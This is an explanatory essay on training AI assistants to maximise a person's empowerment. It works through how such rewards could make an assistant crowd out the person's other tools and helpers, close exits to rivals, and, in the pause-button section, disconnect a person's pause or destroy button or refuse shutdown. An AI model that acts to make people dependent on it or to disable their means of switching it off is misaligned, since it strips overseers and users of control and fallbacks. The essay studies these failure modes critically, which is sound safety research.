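# How an AI assistant rewarded for empowering a person could displace that person's other tools, providers and helpers

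## Empowerment as a reward, and the worry about indispensable assistants

Empowerment measures how much a person's choices can determine what happens. Some researchers propose training AI assistants to increase it by rewarding an assistant when the person it serves gains more influence over what happens. One possible flaw is that the assistant could earn a high reward while the person loses other ways of getting things done.

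Suppose a self-employed designer keeps her own calendar, pays an accountant, has a friend who knows about contracts, and subscribes to invoicing software from two rival companies because each has failed her once. She starts using an AI assistant, and a year later it books her meetings, checks her contracts, sends her invoices and prepares her tax return. She gets more done and is pleased with the assistant.

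Nobody could tell from that description whether she is well served or stuck. Perhaps the accountant would still take her call, and both subscriptions still hold her records. Or perhaps the accountant has given her slot to another client, she and the friend no longer talk about work, both subscriptions have lapsed and their data is gone, and she does not know where her own deadlines are written down. If the assistant goes down or doubles in price, she is far worse off in the second case, even though she could do exactly the same things in both cases the day before.

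### Counting what a person can bring about

The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. Treat the person's action $A$ as the message sent and the resulting state of the world $S$ as the message received. Their *mutual information* is the number of bits that the outcome carries, on average, about the action:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H(S)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the action, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. $I(A;S)$ depends on how the person actually behaves. Someone who always presses the same button transmits no information, however many buttons there are. To measure what she *could* do, we take the largest value of $I(A;S)$ over all the ways she might choose among her actions. Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity*, and Klyubin, Polani and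 Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses.

In the simplest case, a person can choose among $k$ outcomes and always gets the one she picks. Her empowerment is then $\log_2 k$ bits, which is zero for one outcome, one bit for two and three bits for eight. Extra actions that lead to the same outcome add nothing. Unreliability reduces empowerment, so a two-way switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten provides about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

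Nothing in the formula refers to what she wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, built a small example around this. A person has three moves and might hold any of four goals, and the assistant can set up her surroundings in one of two ways:

- Seven switches respond to her, but every goal is out of reach. She has eight options at each step (flip one switch or none), which makes 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits.
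- The switches are dead, but she can reach any goal at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment picks the switches. Partly because empowerment ignores the person's goals in this way, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead measures power by the goals a person could attain.

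### From bacteria to coding assistants

Klyubin and colleagues (2005) wanted a single measure that would fit any organism or robot, and did not have assistants in mind. They observed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Because they define outcomes as what the agent's own sensors register, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as control over the environment together with the ability to sense that control. The 2005 paper also points out that if senses use energy, an animal living in total darkness gains by losing its eyes, because nothing it does affects what they register. This bears on displaced alternatives because, by the same measure, any idle channel that takes resources to maintain is worth dropping.

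An assistant can be designed to maximise a person's empowerment, so that it need not guess the person's goal. Assistants usually infer the goal from behaviour and then help with it, which goes wrong when the designers did not think of the true goal. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), compared the two approaches in a grid world where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides. An assistant that inferred the goal from a short list succeeded in every trial when the list contained the true goal, and the person reached it in 2.6 steps on average. When the list omitted the true goal, success fell to 55 percent, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person was heading for. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person took 4.8 steps on average. Du and colleagues reasonably conclude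 that inferring the goal is better when the possible goals are few and known.

They also give the example of a robot that can open four doors for a person. One door is too small to pass through, and two lead to the same place. Opening the second of those two adds nothing to the person's empowerment, at least as long as neither door ever jams. Likewise, the designer's second invoicing program adds nothing to the designer's empowerment as long as neither program ever fails.

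Du and colleagues then ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game that most players find very hard, alongside a copilot program that could override their thruster commands. True empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the researchers instead gave the copilot a bonus based on how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the bonus. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their left and right control. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

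Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach workable in richer environments by training neural networks to estimate how much information a person's current action carries about future states. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, uses the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum. They proved that over long horizons it gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, provided that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. They tested the assistant with simulated partners, not real people. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91, against 69 for a helper acting at random and 5 for the method of Du and colleagues.

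Dropping the maximum matters for the designer. An accountant she never calls contributes nothing to her effective empowerment, so losing the accountant costs nothing on that score. Channel capacity would register the loss, but only if the accountant could achieve something that her other routes could not, or achieve it more reliably. (This follows from the definitions; Myers and colleagues do not discuss it. The risk they do discuss is that a person may want to give up options, as a couple does in having a child.)

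Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, to their knowledge for the first time. Their method relies on how predictable text is, rather than computing anyone's future power directly. When a programmer types boilerplate, the next words are predictable and typing them decides little. The method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the continuation is. It keeps the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. The assistant learns to fill in the obvious part and hand over to the programmer where a real choice begins. The training programs were solutions to 4,138 competition problems, written by another language model standing in for the human.

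Eighteen people then tried it in a double-blind study. Each worked alone on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was a small Llama model trained by the new method, and the other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, capped |
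|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), and so is the difference in acceptance. Participants also rated the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61 percent of the time, but that could easily be chance with 18 people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* was published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and its abstract there still includes the preference and acceptance results. It omits the 192 percent average gain in success rate for simulated programmers that was in the 2025 abstract.

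This is decent evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. The empowerment reward is also in about its least threatening form here, because the assistant can only propose text and can't act on the programmer's other tools. It takes over the routine part of the work, and a 15-minute session can't show whether programmers who stop writing that part remain able to write it.

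### What exactly would go wrong

A *control channel* here means any route by which the designer brings about outcomes. Hers are her own skill, the accountant, the friend, each software provider and the assistant. (This is a looser use of "channel" than in information theory, which would treat all her routes together as one channel.) Three things can happen to her, and they are easy to confuse.

1. The assistant's *control share* rises. This is the fraction of her outcomes that come about through it.
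2. The other control channels decay or disappear. Where the assistant's growth or actions cause this, it is *crowding out*. The assistant might cancel a subscription as a duplicate, or the designer might simply stop ringing the accountant.
3. Her *fallback power* falls. This is what she could still bring about if the assistant were absent.

An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose she could reliably choose among 8 outcomes before the assistant came and can choose among 32 with it, and that the assistant can do everything her other channels did.

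| Situation | Assistant's control share | Power now | Fallback power | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 0% | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| A year on, alternatives intact | 100% | 5 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| A year on, one invoicing provider gone | 100% | 5 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| A year on, almost everything else gone | 100% | 5 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |

The *dependence gap* in the last column is her power with the assistant minus her fallback power. In the second row, she does everything through the assistant but has lost nothing. In the third, she has lost an alternative, but she had *redundancy*, meaning more than one channel to the same outcome, so the remaining provider covers for the missing one (though losing that one too would reduce her fallback power). Only the last row shows the failure, where crowding out has cut her fallback power while her power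 with the assistant stays high. A reward based only on "power now" would be the same 5 bits in each of the last three rows.

Any useful tool would widen the gap, so a wide gap does not prove the failure. In the second row, it grows from 0 to 2 bits purely because the assistant is good. Comparing her fallback power with what it was a year ago isn't quite enough either, because accountants retire and software companies fold even without the assistant. The fair comparison is with the fallback power she would have had by now without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly.

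I think fallback power matters even if the assistant never goes away, because the person's ability to refuse a higher price or worse terms depends on what she could do instead and on her *switching cost*. This is what she would lose in money, time, data or familiarity by changing provider.

The same holds for organisations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still find it hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative.

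### What can count as evidence

No deployed assistant is known to have been trained on an empowerment reward. The systems described above are research prototypes, and commercial assistants are trained in other ways. The evidence on whether such a reward would crowd out alternatives therefore comes either from tests of the reward in artificial settings or from realistic settings that don't involve the reward.

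Mathematics belongs to the direct kind. A proof or a worked example can establish that a perfect maximiser of a given quantity, in a given model of the world, would prefer one action to another, but not that a trained system would find that action or that the model resembles a designer's working life. Experiments with trained agents fill part of this gap. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds to raise a user's empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander's empowerment. Results like theirs can show that ordinary training produces harmful side effects that nobody intended. But their worlds consist of boxes and walls, and the person who loses power is the bystander, not the user.

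Economic theory and competition cases concern real providers and customers, but those providers were pursuing profit. The mechanism still applies to an assistant with a different goal, because a customer whose records are in one company's format has just as much trouble leaving whatever the company's motive. Anyone who thinks an empowerment reward would give an assistant a motive similar to profit would need to argue for that from the reward itself.

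Studies of today's users have a similar limit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes people who consult the AI across every major part of their lives, dismiss therapy or family as no help, and worry about reaching message limits. This looks much like the last row of the table, but Claude is not known to have been trained to empower anyone in the technical sense, so the resemblance is an analogy. Conversations alone also don't establish the order of events, since some of these users may have turned to the AI because their other support had already failed them.

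The most direct test would be to take the assistant away after the person has used it for a while and see what they can still do. Neither study with human participants did this. Du and colleagues let their players practise before introducing the copilots, and Ellis and colleagues had their programmers work alone for the first 25 minutes, but both studies ended with the assistant on.

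## When an empowerment reward favours removing alternatives

If an assistant's reward is the designer's channel capacity, the assistant has no direct reason to take anything away from her. That is the best argument against the worry about crowding out, and it follows from one word in the definition, "maximum". It also has gaps through which alternatives can disappear. (Arguments and numbers that come without a paper's name are new here and follow from the definitions.)

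### What channel capacity rules out

Suppose the designer has actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and each leads to the various outcomes with fixed probabilities. Her empowerment is the largest mutual information she could get by spreading her choices over those actions. Now take away $a_n$, and suppose the other actions work exactly as before. She can still spread her choices over what remains in any way she likes, but all of those ways were open to her already, since she could always have ignored $a_n$. A maximum over fewer possibilities can't be larger:

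$$\max_{p:\ p(a_n)=0} I(A;S) \;\le\; \max_{p}\, I(A;S)$$

If everything else stays the same, losing the accountant can only lower her empowerment or leave it unchanged.

In the switchboard example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the capacity-maximising assistant blocks every route to the person's goals. This apparent contradiction arises because the assistant has only two settings, each of which disables something, and it can keep the switches working only by blocking the goals. If a third setting left both working, the assistant would choose it. Reaching a goal ends the episode, so the person would have the 512 switch histories plus 4 that reach a goal at the first step, 32 at the second and 256 at the third. Those 804 histories give 9.65 bits, compared with 9 bits from the switches alone.

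The guarantee holds only if the reward is a true maximum. Most trained systems instead use effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no work that has maximised the capacity itself at scale in high-dimensional continuous environments. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment can close the gap between the two measures by changing its own behaviour, but the gap remains for an assistant because it can't choose the designer's behaviour.

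*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something else. If the agent picks evenly among all 100, the mutual information between action and outcome is about 0.08 bits, because the outcome is nearly always the same. The capacity is 1 bit, because the actions have two distinct effects. The paper uses this example to argue that capacity is better at finding interesting states, and is not about assistants. But if 98 of the 99 duplicates were deleted, the capacity would stay at 1 bit while the mutual information under even picking would rise from 0.08 bits to 1. An assistant trained to increase that mutual information, with a model of the designer as someone who picks at random, would therefore earn a large reward for removing her duplicate tools.

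The guarantee also covers only a single moment, whereas a trained assistant usually collects its reward over many. Yang and colleagues rewarded their assistants at every step for the user's empowerment in whatever state the user had reached. An assistant rewarded this way can gain by closing an exit. Suppose the designer can bring about 16 outcomes with the assistant, and can also move to a rival that offers only 8. She has 17 options, or 4.09 bits, with the exit open and 16 options, or 4 bits, with it closed. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that she leaves, and that once she leaves she never comes back.

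| Total reward over | Exit open | Exit closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.07 bits | 8.00 bits |
| 3 months | 11.95 bits | 12.00 bits |
| 12 months | 43.8 bits | 48.0 bits |

This assistant is rewarded for her empowerment, whoever supplies it, so it gains nothing from being the one she uses. If the rival were the stronger of the two, the same calculation would favour sending her there. She might still have good reasons to prefer the weaker rival, such as price or privacy, but a count of outcomes doesn't include them.

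Apart from these two gaps, she can lose the alternatives under any of five conditions: the assistant duplicates them, they add noise, they compete for her resources, the score does not cover them, or the reward includes the assistant's own share of control.

### Duplicates and unreliable copies

A duplicate of a reliable assistant adds no capacity, like the redundant door in the example of Du and colleagues. Neither does a route that is worse than the assistant. Suppose the accountant files the designer's tax return nine times out of ten and otherwise misses the deadline. With a perfectly reliable assistant, the designer can decide for certain whether the return is filed. She could therefore imitate the accountant by rolling a ten-sided die and having the assistant file the return unless she rolls a one. Her capacity is the same without the accountant, who offers only a lottery over outcomes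 she can already choose.

In this way, one reliable assistant can make a whole set of decent but imperfect helpers worthless under the measure. The score is the same with or without the accountant, so the assistant has no reason to drive the accountant away. But it also has no reason to intervene when the accountant is about to give her slot to someone else, and any small drawback to keeping the accountant is enough to make the score favour losing the accountant.

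### Helpers who act unasked

The accountant acts when the designer asks. Suppose her friend reads contracts on the friend's own initiative, and reverses her decision to accept or strike out a clause 11 percent of the time. For a two-way choice that comes out wrong with probability $e$, the capacity is

$$C = 1 - h(e), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

With $e = 0.11$, $h(e)$ is almost exactly 0.5, so one reversal in nine halves her capacity. Removing the friend restores it from 0.5 bits to 1. The guarantee doesn't apply here because the friend was never one of her options. Removing the friend changes what her own actions lead to, so the rest does not stay the same.

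Even if the friend steps in only when she is about to sign something foolish, a good correction lowers capacity as much as a bad one, because the formula does not include her goals. A friend who reversed every decision would not lower capacity at all, since $h(1) = 0$ and her choice would still fully determine the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal. If somebody rewires an interface so that each goal delivers the outcome of a different goal, that information stays the same, though the person may never get what they want.

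The size of the penalty also depends on what counts as the outcome. If the contract software records the friend's edits as tracked changes, and those records are part of the outcome, anyone can use them to work out what she chose. Her capacity then returns to 1 bit, even though the friend overrules her just as often. A designer could therefore give human helpers some protection by including a record of who did what in the outcome.

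How often this incentive would bite depends on the assistant's model of the helper. If the model predicts correctly when the friend will step in, there is less noise to remove. (Yang and colleagues suggest noise as the reason why some gridworld assistants froze a bystander, mainly those that inferred the user's goal.)

### Limited money, time and attention

Keeping a channel open takes money or effort. The subscriptions have fees, and the accountant needs paperwork in a certain format every quarter. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accounts for this with *feasible empowerment*, a version of the measure that calculates capacity over only the sequences of actions that a starting budget covers.

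When a person's budget is limited, dropping one channel frees money for another. Suppose the designer spends 20 euros a month on a second invoicing program that duplicates what the assistant does, and a larger plan for the assistant costs 20 euros more a month and adds 4 outcomes to the existing 16. Moving the money to the larger plan raises her empowerment from 4 bits to 4.32. The reward favours dropping the program because the larger plan is a better use of the 20 euros. If she had another 20 euros to spare, she could keep the program and still buy the larger plan.

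Attention is scarcer than money for many people, and here a more realistic measure makes the problem worse. Channel capacity takes no account of human error, so a capacity maximiser would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham instead model a person who sometimes picks the wrong option, and does so more often as the menu gets longer. Their measure of power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

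where $C_g$ is the chance that the person attains goal $g$ when trying to, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that favours reliable attainment (they recommend 2, which squares the chances). They prove that the best number of options is then about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the right one.

For someone with $\beta = 2$, the best menu has about 6 options. She picks the option she meant 60 percent of the time, and her power is 1.09 bits. With 16 options she does so only 33 percent of the time, and her power falls to 0.80 bits.

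Heitzig and Potham see this as an advantage of their measure because it keeps the assistant from overwhelming people, and for a menu on a screen they are surely right. But the same formula applies to suppliers, where an accountant the designer has to remember and compare with others is one more item on the list. There could also be a feedback loop. If the designer gets worse at choosing because the assistant does most of it for her, and $\beta$ drops to 1, the best menu shrinks to about two options.

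### Alternatives that the score does not cover

Nobody can compute the capacity of a real person's whole life, so a working system would have to estimate it from what the developer can record, most obviously the assistant's own log of requests and results.

Suppose the designer can bring about 16 outcomes through the assistant and 4 others only through the accountant. Her 20 outcomes give her 4.32 bits of power, but the log covers only the assistant's 16, so her power measured from the log is 4 bits. Then the accountant leaves, and the assistant learns to do 2 of the 4 missing things. She now has 18 outcomes, or 4.17 bits, and the log covers all of them. Her measured power has risen by 0.17 bits although her true power has fallen by 0.15, so a reward based on the log would be positive for a change that left her worse off.

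The same gap affects monitoring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to use interaction logs to estimate a lower limit on how much outcomes still reveal about people's goals. The estimate requires only how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals are satisfied in a typical stretch of interaction, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. They propose it for tracking gradual disempowerment and stress that it is for measuring, not training. An estimate based only on the assistant's logs would also miss the accountant.

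Shortcuts in calculating empowerment can also leave out alternatives. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks. One remedy it describes is *impoverished empowerment*, which keeps only the sequences that contribute most to the total and builds longer ones from them. A backup contributes nothing on a day when everything works, so it would be among the first things dropped. Another remedy is to look only a few steps ahead. Yang and colleagues used three steps, and Jung and colleagues mostly used three or five. Those choices are sensible in a small simulated world, but an assistant that looks only a few days ahead would not count an accountant who takes three weeks to reply.

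### A reward for the assistant's own control share

So far, the assistant's control share has risen as a by-product. It could also be part of the reward. Write the reward as

$$R = E + \lambda\,\sigma$$

where $E$ is the person's empowerment in bits, $\sigma$ is the assistant's control share and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. Taking over a channel that carries a fraction $s$ of her outcomes, at a cost of $\Delta$ bits of empowerment, then pays whenever $\lambda s > \Delta$. For a duplicate, $\Delta$ is zero, so any positive weight is enough. With $\lambda = 1$, an accountant who handles a tenth of her outcomes is worth 0.10 bits to remove. That would outweigh the loss of an outcome that only the accountant could provide, since going from 17 outcomes to 16 costs just 0.09.

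Researchers have deliberately built something similar into video game characters. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes a computer-controlled opponent that maximises its own empowerment and minimises the player's. A third, separately weighted term, *transfer empowerment*, is the opponent's capacity to affect what the player perceives, and is meant to keep the opponent close enough to affect the player. Du and colleagues mention an earlier friendly version, in which a companion's reward combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and its influence on the player.

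Transfer empowerment differs from control share but also favours removing alternatives. It is the capacity of a channel from the assistant to the person, and anyone else who affects what the person perceives is noise in that channel. The accountant and the friend would therefore reduce the assistant's reward, even if they did only what the designer asked. Du and colleagues also mention a later proposal that rewarded the person's influence on the agent instead. This is better because it favours a responsive assistant, but it still doesn't count an accountant's responsiveness.

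A commercial developer could end up with such a reward term without using any theory, by counting each task that a customer completes through the assistant as a success.

### An example worked through

Several of these conditions can act together. Suppose the designer's own tools let her bring about 4 outcomes (2 bits), and the assistant lets her bring about 16 (4 bits), including those 4. The assistant can replace her tools by moving her calendar and invoices into its own storage and letting the old programs lapse. Having everything in one place lets it do one new thing, such as shifting a deadline automatically when a client pays late.

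| | Tools kept | Tools absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Power with the assistant | 4 bits (16 outcomes) | 4.09 bits (17 outcomes) |
| Fallback power | 2 bits (4 outcomes) | 0 bits (1 outcome) |
| Dependence gap | 2 bits | 4.09 bits |
| Average power if the assistant is absent 1% of the time | 3.98 bits | 4.05 bits |
| Average power if the assistant is absent 10% of the time | 3.80 bits | 3.68 bits |

If the assistant's model of the world has no absences in it, absorbing the tools wins. It would still win if the new outcome added a millionth of a bit, because the tools add nothing at all while the assistant is there. If the assistant is absent a fraction $f$ of the time, keeping the tools gives the higher average when

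$$4(1-f) + 2f > 4.09(1-f)$$

which works out at $f$ above about 4.2 percent, or 15 days a year. More generally, if absorbing gains $g$ bits and costs $b$ bits of fallback power, keeping the tools is better only when $f$ exceeds $g/(g+b)$. A service that is down for three days a year would fall well short of that here. So an assistant with an accurate forecast of its own outages would still absorb the tools, and a more dependable one would have even less reason to leave them alone.

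The 4.2 percent depends on taking a plain average, in which a day with no power at all can be made up for by slightly better days. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give periods of low power extra weight. If their two relevant parameters are both 1, the quantity to minimise is the average of $2^{-I}$, and the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent, or less than two days a year. That is a large improvement from a change in how the bits are added up, but it does nothing if the model contains no absences. (Heitzig and Potham suggest adding them to the model as a hedge.)

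The example also treats the new outcome as worth as much as any of the four she could once manage alone. Ji and colleagues prove that in small discrete worlds, a state with high capacity guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal if every kind of goal is equally likely. Without that condition, the ability can be zero. If she mostly needs to send invoices and meet deadlines, the automatic rescheduling does little to make up for being unable to do either by herself.

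### When a spare route counts

Redundancy increases the reward once the calculation includes the assistant's failures. If two independent routes to an outcome each work 90 percent of the time, both fail 1 percent of the time, so at least one works 99 percent of the time. If the designer can choose among 16 outcomes and sees at once when an attempt has failed, her capacity is 4 bits multiplied by the success rate. The last column gives Heitzig and Potham's measure with squared chances.

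| Routes to each outcome | Success rate | Capacity | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, working 90% of the time | 90% | 3.60 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Two independent, 90% each | 99% | 3.96 bits | 3.97 bits |
| One, working 99.9% of the time | 99.9% | 3.996 bits | 3.997 bits |
| The same, plus an independent 90% route | 99.99% | 3.9996 bits | 3.9997 bits |

A spare route that works 90 percent of the time adds 0.36 bits of capacity if the assistant fails one time in ten, but only 0.0036 bits if the assistant fails one time in a thousand. So the reward for keeping alternatives shrinks as the assistant improves, which is also when people are most likely to stop using those alternatives. The spare adds this much only if it fails independently of the assistant. If the accountant's software runs on the same cloud servers as the assistant, both may well fail on the same day, and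 the spare then adds very little.

An empowerment reward may favour absorbing the designer's tools even if the assistant is unreliable. Suppose that each task the assistant does succeeds 90 percent of the time and that her own tools never fail. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, the sum of squared chances is $12 \times 0.81 + 4 \times 1 = 13.72$ if she keeps the tools and $17 \times 0.81 = 13.77$ if the assistant absorbs them, so absorbing them scores slightly higher. Keeping the tools scores higher only if the assistant fails at more than about 10.6 percent of tasks. This threshold is higher than the 4.2 percent for absences because scattered failures slightly reduce the chance of each outcome, while an absence removes every outcome at once.

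### Exclusion, side effect and neglect

The designer may lose her accountant in much the same way under any of these conditions, but the reward's role differs. In *deliberate exclusion*, the loss itself raises the score, so an assistant that plans well will tend to bring it about. ("Deliberate" means only that the plan aims at the loss, with or without ill will.) In a *side effect*, something else raises the score and also causes the loss. In *neglect*, the channel decays on its own, the score doesn't change, and the assistant does nothing about it.

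One way to tell whether a person's loss of their accountant is a side effect, exclusion or neglect is to imagine offering the assistant the same gain with the accountant still in place. If the loss is a side effect, the assistant has no reason to refuse. If it is exclusion, the offer is contradictory, because the accountant's absence is the gain. If it is neglect, there is no gain to offer.

| Condition | What the loss alone does to the score | Result |
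|---|---|---|
| The assistant reliably duplicates the channel | Nothing | Neglect |
| A helper acts unasked | Raises it | Deliberate exclusion |
| Channels compete for money, time or attention | Nothing or a small reduction, outweighed by what the freed resources buy | Side effect |
| The score covers only what passes through the assistant | Nothing, until the work moves to the assistant | Neglect, then a reward for taking over the work |
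| The reward includes control share | Raises it | Deliberate exclusion |

The overlong menu is a borderline case. It looks like exclusion because the score rises as soon as the accountant is off the list. But hiding the accountant's name on the screen would raise the score as much as ending the relationship, at least until the person forgets the name. The closed exit is clearly exclusion, since the whole gain comes from her being unable to leave. Absorbing the tools is a side effect, because an assistant that could reschedule deadlines while leaving the old programs running would score just as well.

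A rule that forbids the assistant to cancel the designer's subscriptions or contact her helpers would block the crudest exclusion and some side effects. It would not prevent neglect, which involves no action to forbid. In one of Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant learned to leave the box there. To prevent similar neglect of her accountant, the reward would have to favour keeping alternatives available while the designer doesn't need them.

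## Dependence, the pause button and planning for the assistant's failure

An assistant has a reason to keep the designer's alternatives in working order only if its plans include times when she has to manage without it. That could happen because she has switched it off or because it has failed. Heitzig and Potham analyse switching off in a small model with a pause button, and they propose a remedy for failure. (The designer's numbers below follow from their definitions but are not in their papers.)

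### Power as a count of attainable goals

Their measure sums the squared chances of attaining each possible goal and expresses the total in bits. A goal can be any set of states of the world, and a chance counts for less if the person would have to wait. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, the same number channel capacity gives.

The two measures differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the designer can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. The outcome always reveals which toss she chose, so her channel capacity is 1 bit. But she can't bring about any of the four outcomes more than half the time. Squaring her best chance of each outcome and adding the results gives $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, so her goal-based power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If one of $k$ outcomes happened with equal probability whatever she did, her power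 would be $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the $\log_2 k$ she would have with full control. Heitzig and Potham give this symmetry as one reason for squaring the chances.

The measure also gives more credit than channel capacity does to the friend who reads contracts unasked, because it allows for human error. If the designer mistakenly accepts or rejects a clause 11 percent of the time, her power over that choice is 0.66 bits. A friend who catches every mistake raises it to 1 bit.

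### When the pause button stays connected

In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, a person has power $y$ while a robot is active and a lower power $x$ while it is paused or destroyed. The robot can connect a pause button, a destroy button, both or neither. A connected button adds to her power, because pausing the robot is one of the things she might want to do. But she may press it and drop from $y$ to $x$. The robot assumes that at any later step she will have it paused with probability $p$, and it weights each step by $\gamma$ relative to the one before.

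When $x$ and $y$ are both large compared with the gap between them, connecting the pause button beats connecting neither button if

$$p\,\gamma\,(y-x) < 1$$

The 1 is the extra goal the button gives her, and the left side is the average number of goals she loses to pauses.

This reading takes $x$ and $y$ as numbers of attainable goals. The 2026 paper calls them power, which it otherwise measures in bits, but its proof scores them in the way its definitions prescribe for numbers of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, explicitly count goals. The choice of unit matters a great deal, because each extra bit doubles the number of goals. If $x$ and $y$ are in bits, and the parameters that give low power extra weight are set to 1, the definitions lead to a different condition:

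$$p\,\gamma\,(2^{\,y-x}-1) < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot connects the pause button only if $p$ is below these values:

| Gap between $y$ and $x$ | If the gap is in goals | If the gap is in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Heitzig and Potham also solved one case numerically, with $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Unless the chance of destruction is negligible, the robot connects the pause button but not the destroy button when $p$ is below about 1/11. This limit is slightly stricter than the table's approximate value of 0.10. The approximation gets worse as the gap between $x$ and $y$ grows. With $y = 100$ and $x = 50$, the limit is about 0.01 instead of 0.02.

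Bits are the natural measure for the designer, who has 5 bits of power with the assistant. While her alternatives were intact, her dependence gap was 2 bits, and the assistant would leave the pause button connected as long as it expected her to pause it less than 34 percent of the time. After she had lost almost all her alternatives, the gap was 4 bits and the limit fell to about 7 percent. If the assistant expects her to pause it one day in ten, it would therefore leave the button connected while she has her alternatives, but disconnect it once she has lost them.

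The rule also removes the button from the people most likely to use it. When $p$ is close to 1, the robot disconnects both buttons unless the person is almost as well off without its help. The model counts every pause as a period of lost help and leaves out the possibility that she pauses the robot because its help has gone wrong.

A destroy button is harder to justify because the loss is permanent. With a gap of 10 goals and a 5 percent chance of a pause, the robot connects the button only if the chance of destruction is below about one in a thousand per step. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may refuse to be paused or destroyed, but they argue that it does so only when this increases human power as they measure it, so the refusal may not be undesirable. That argument depends on the accuracy of both the measure and the robot's model of the world, and a person often reaches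 for an off switch because she has stopped trusting them.

### What the pause button does for the alternatives

The robot never gains just from lowering $x$. If a button is connected, a lower $x$ increases the loss from each pause, and if neither is connected, $x$ makes no difference. An assistant with this objective therefore has no incentive to drive the accountant away just to become indispensable. This is an advantage over a reward that includes the assistant's control share.

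But once both buttons are disconnected, the robot predicts that it will always be active, so its objective no longer depends on $x$. Any gain in $y$, however small, then outweighs the loss of every alternative.

The earlier example of absorbed tools shows how much depends on the pause button. In that example, the assistant can add a 17th outcome by replacing the tools that give the designer 4 outcomes of her own. Here the assistant also decides about the pause button, with the parameters that weight low power set to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

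| Expected share of time paused | Pause button | Her own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Connected | Absorbed |
| 0.5% to 30% | Connected | Kept |
| Above 30% | Disconnected | Absorbed |

If she hardly ever pauses the assistant, her fallback power is needed too rarely to give the assistant a reason to keep her tools. If she pauses it moderately often, the assistant keeps them. If she pauses it frequently, the assistant earns more reward by disconnecting the pause button, and then it has no reason to keep her tools. A developer could prevent this by making the button impossible to disconnect. In this example, the assistant would then keep her tools at any pause rate above 0.5 percent.

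### Planning to break down

To address dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if it might break. In the simpler version, the developer gives the robot's world model a rate $\delta$ at which the robot stops working, temporarily or permanently. In the stronger version, the robot plans for the possibility that it instead becomes permanently corrupted and starts to minimise human power. They write that the simpler version should prevent policies that make people depend too much on the robot's presence, but they offer no proof or experiment.

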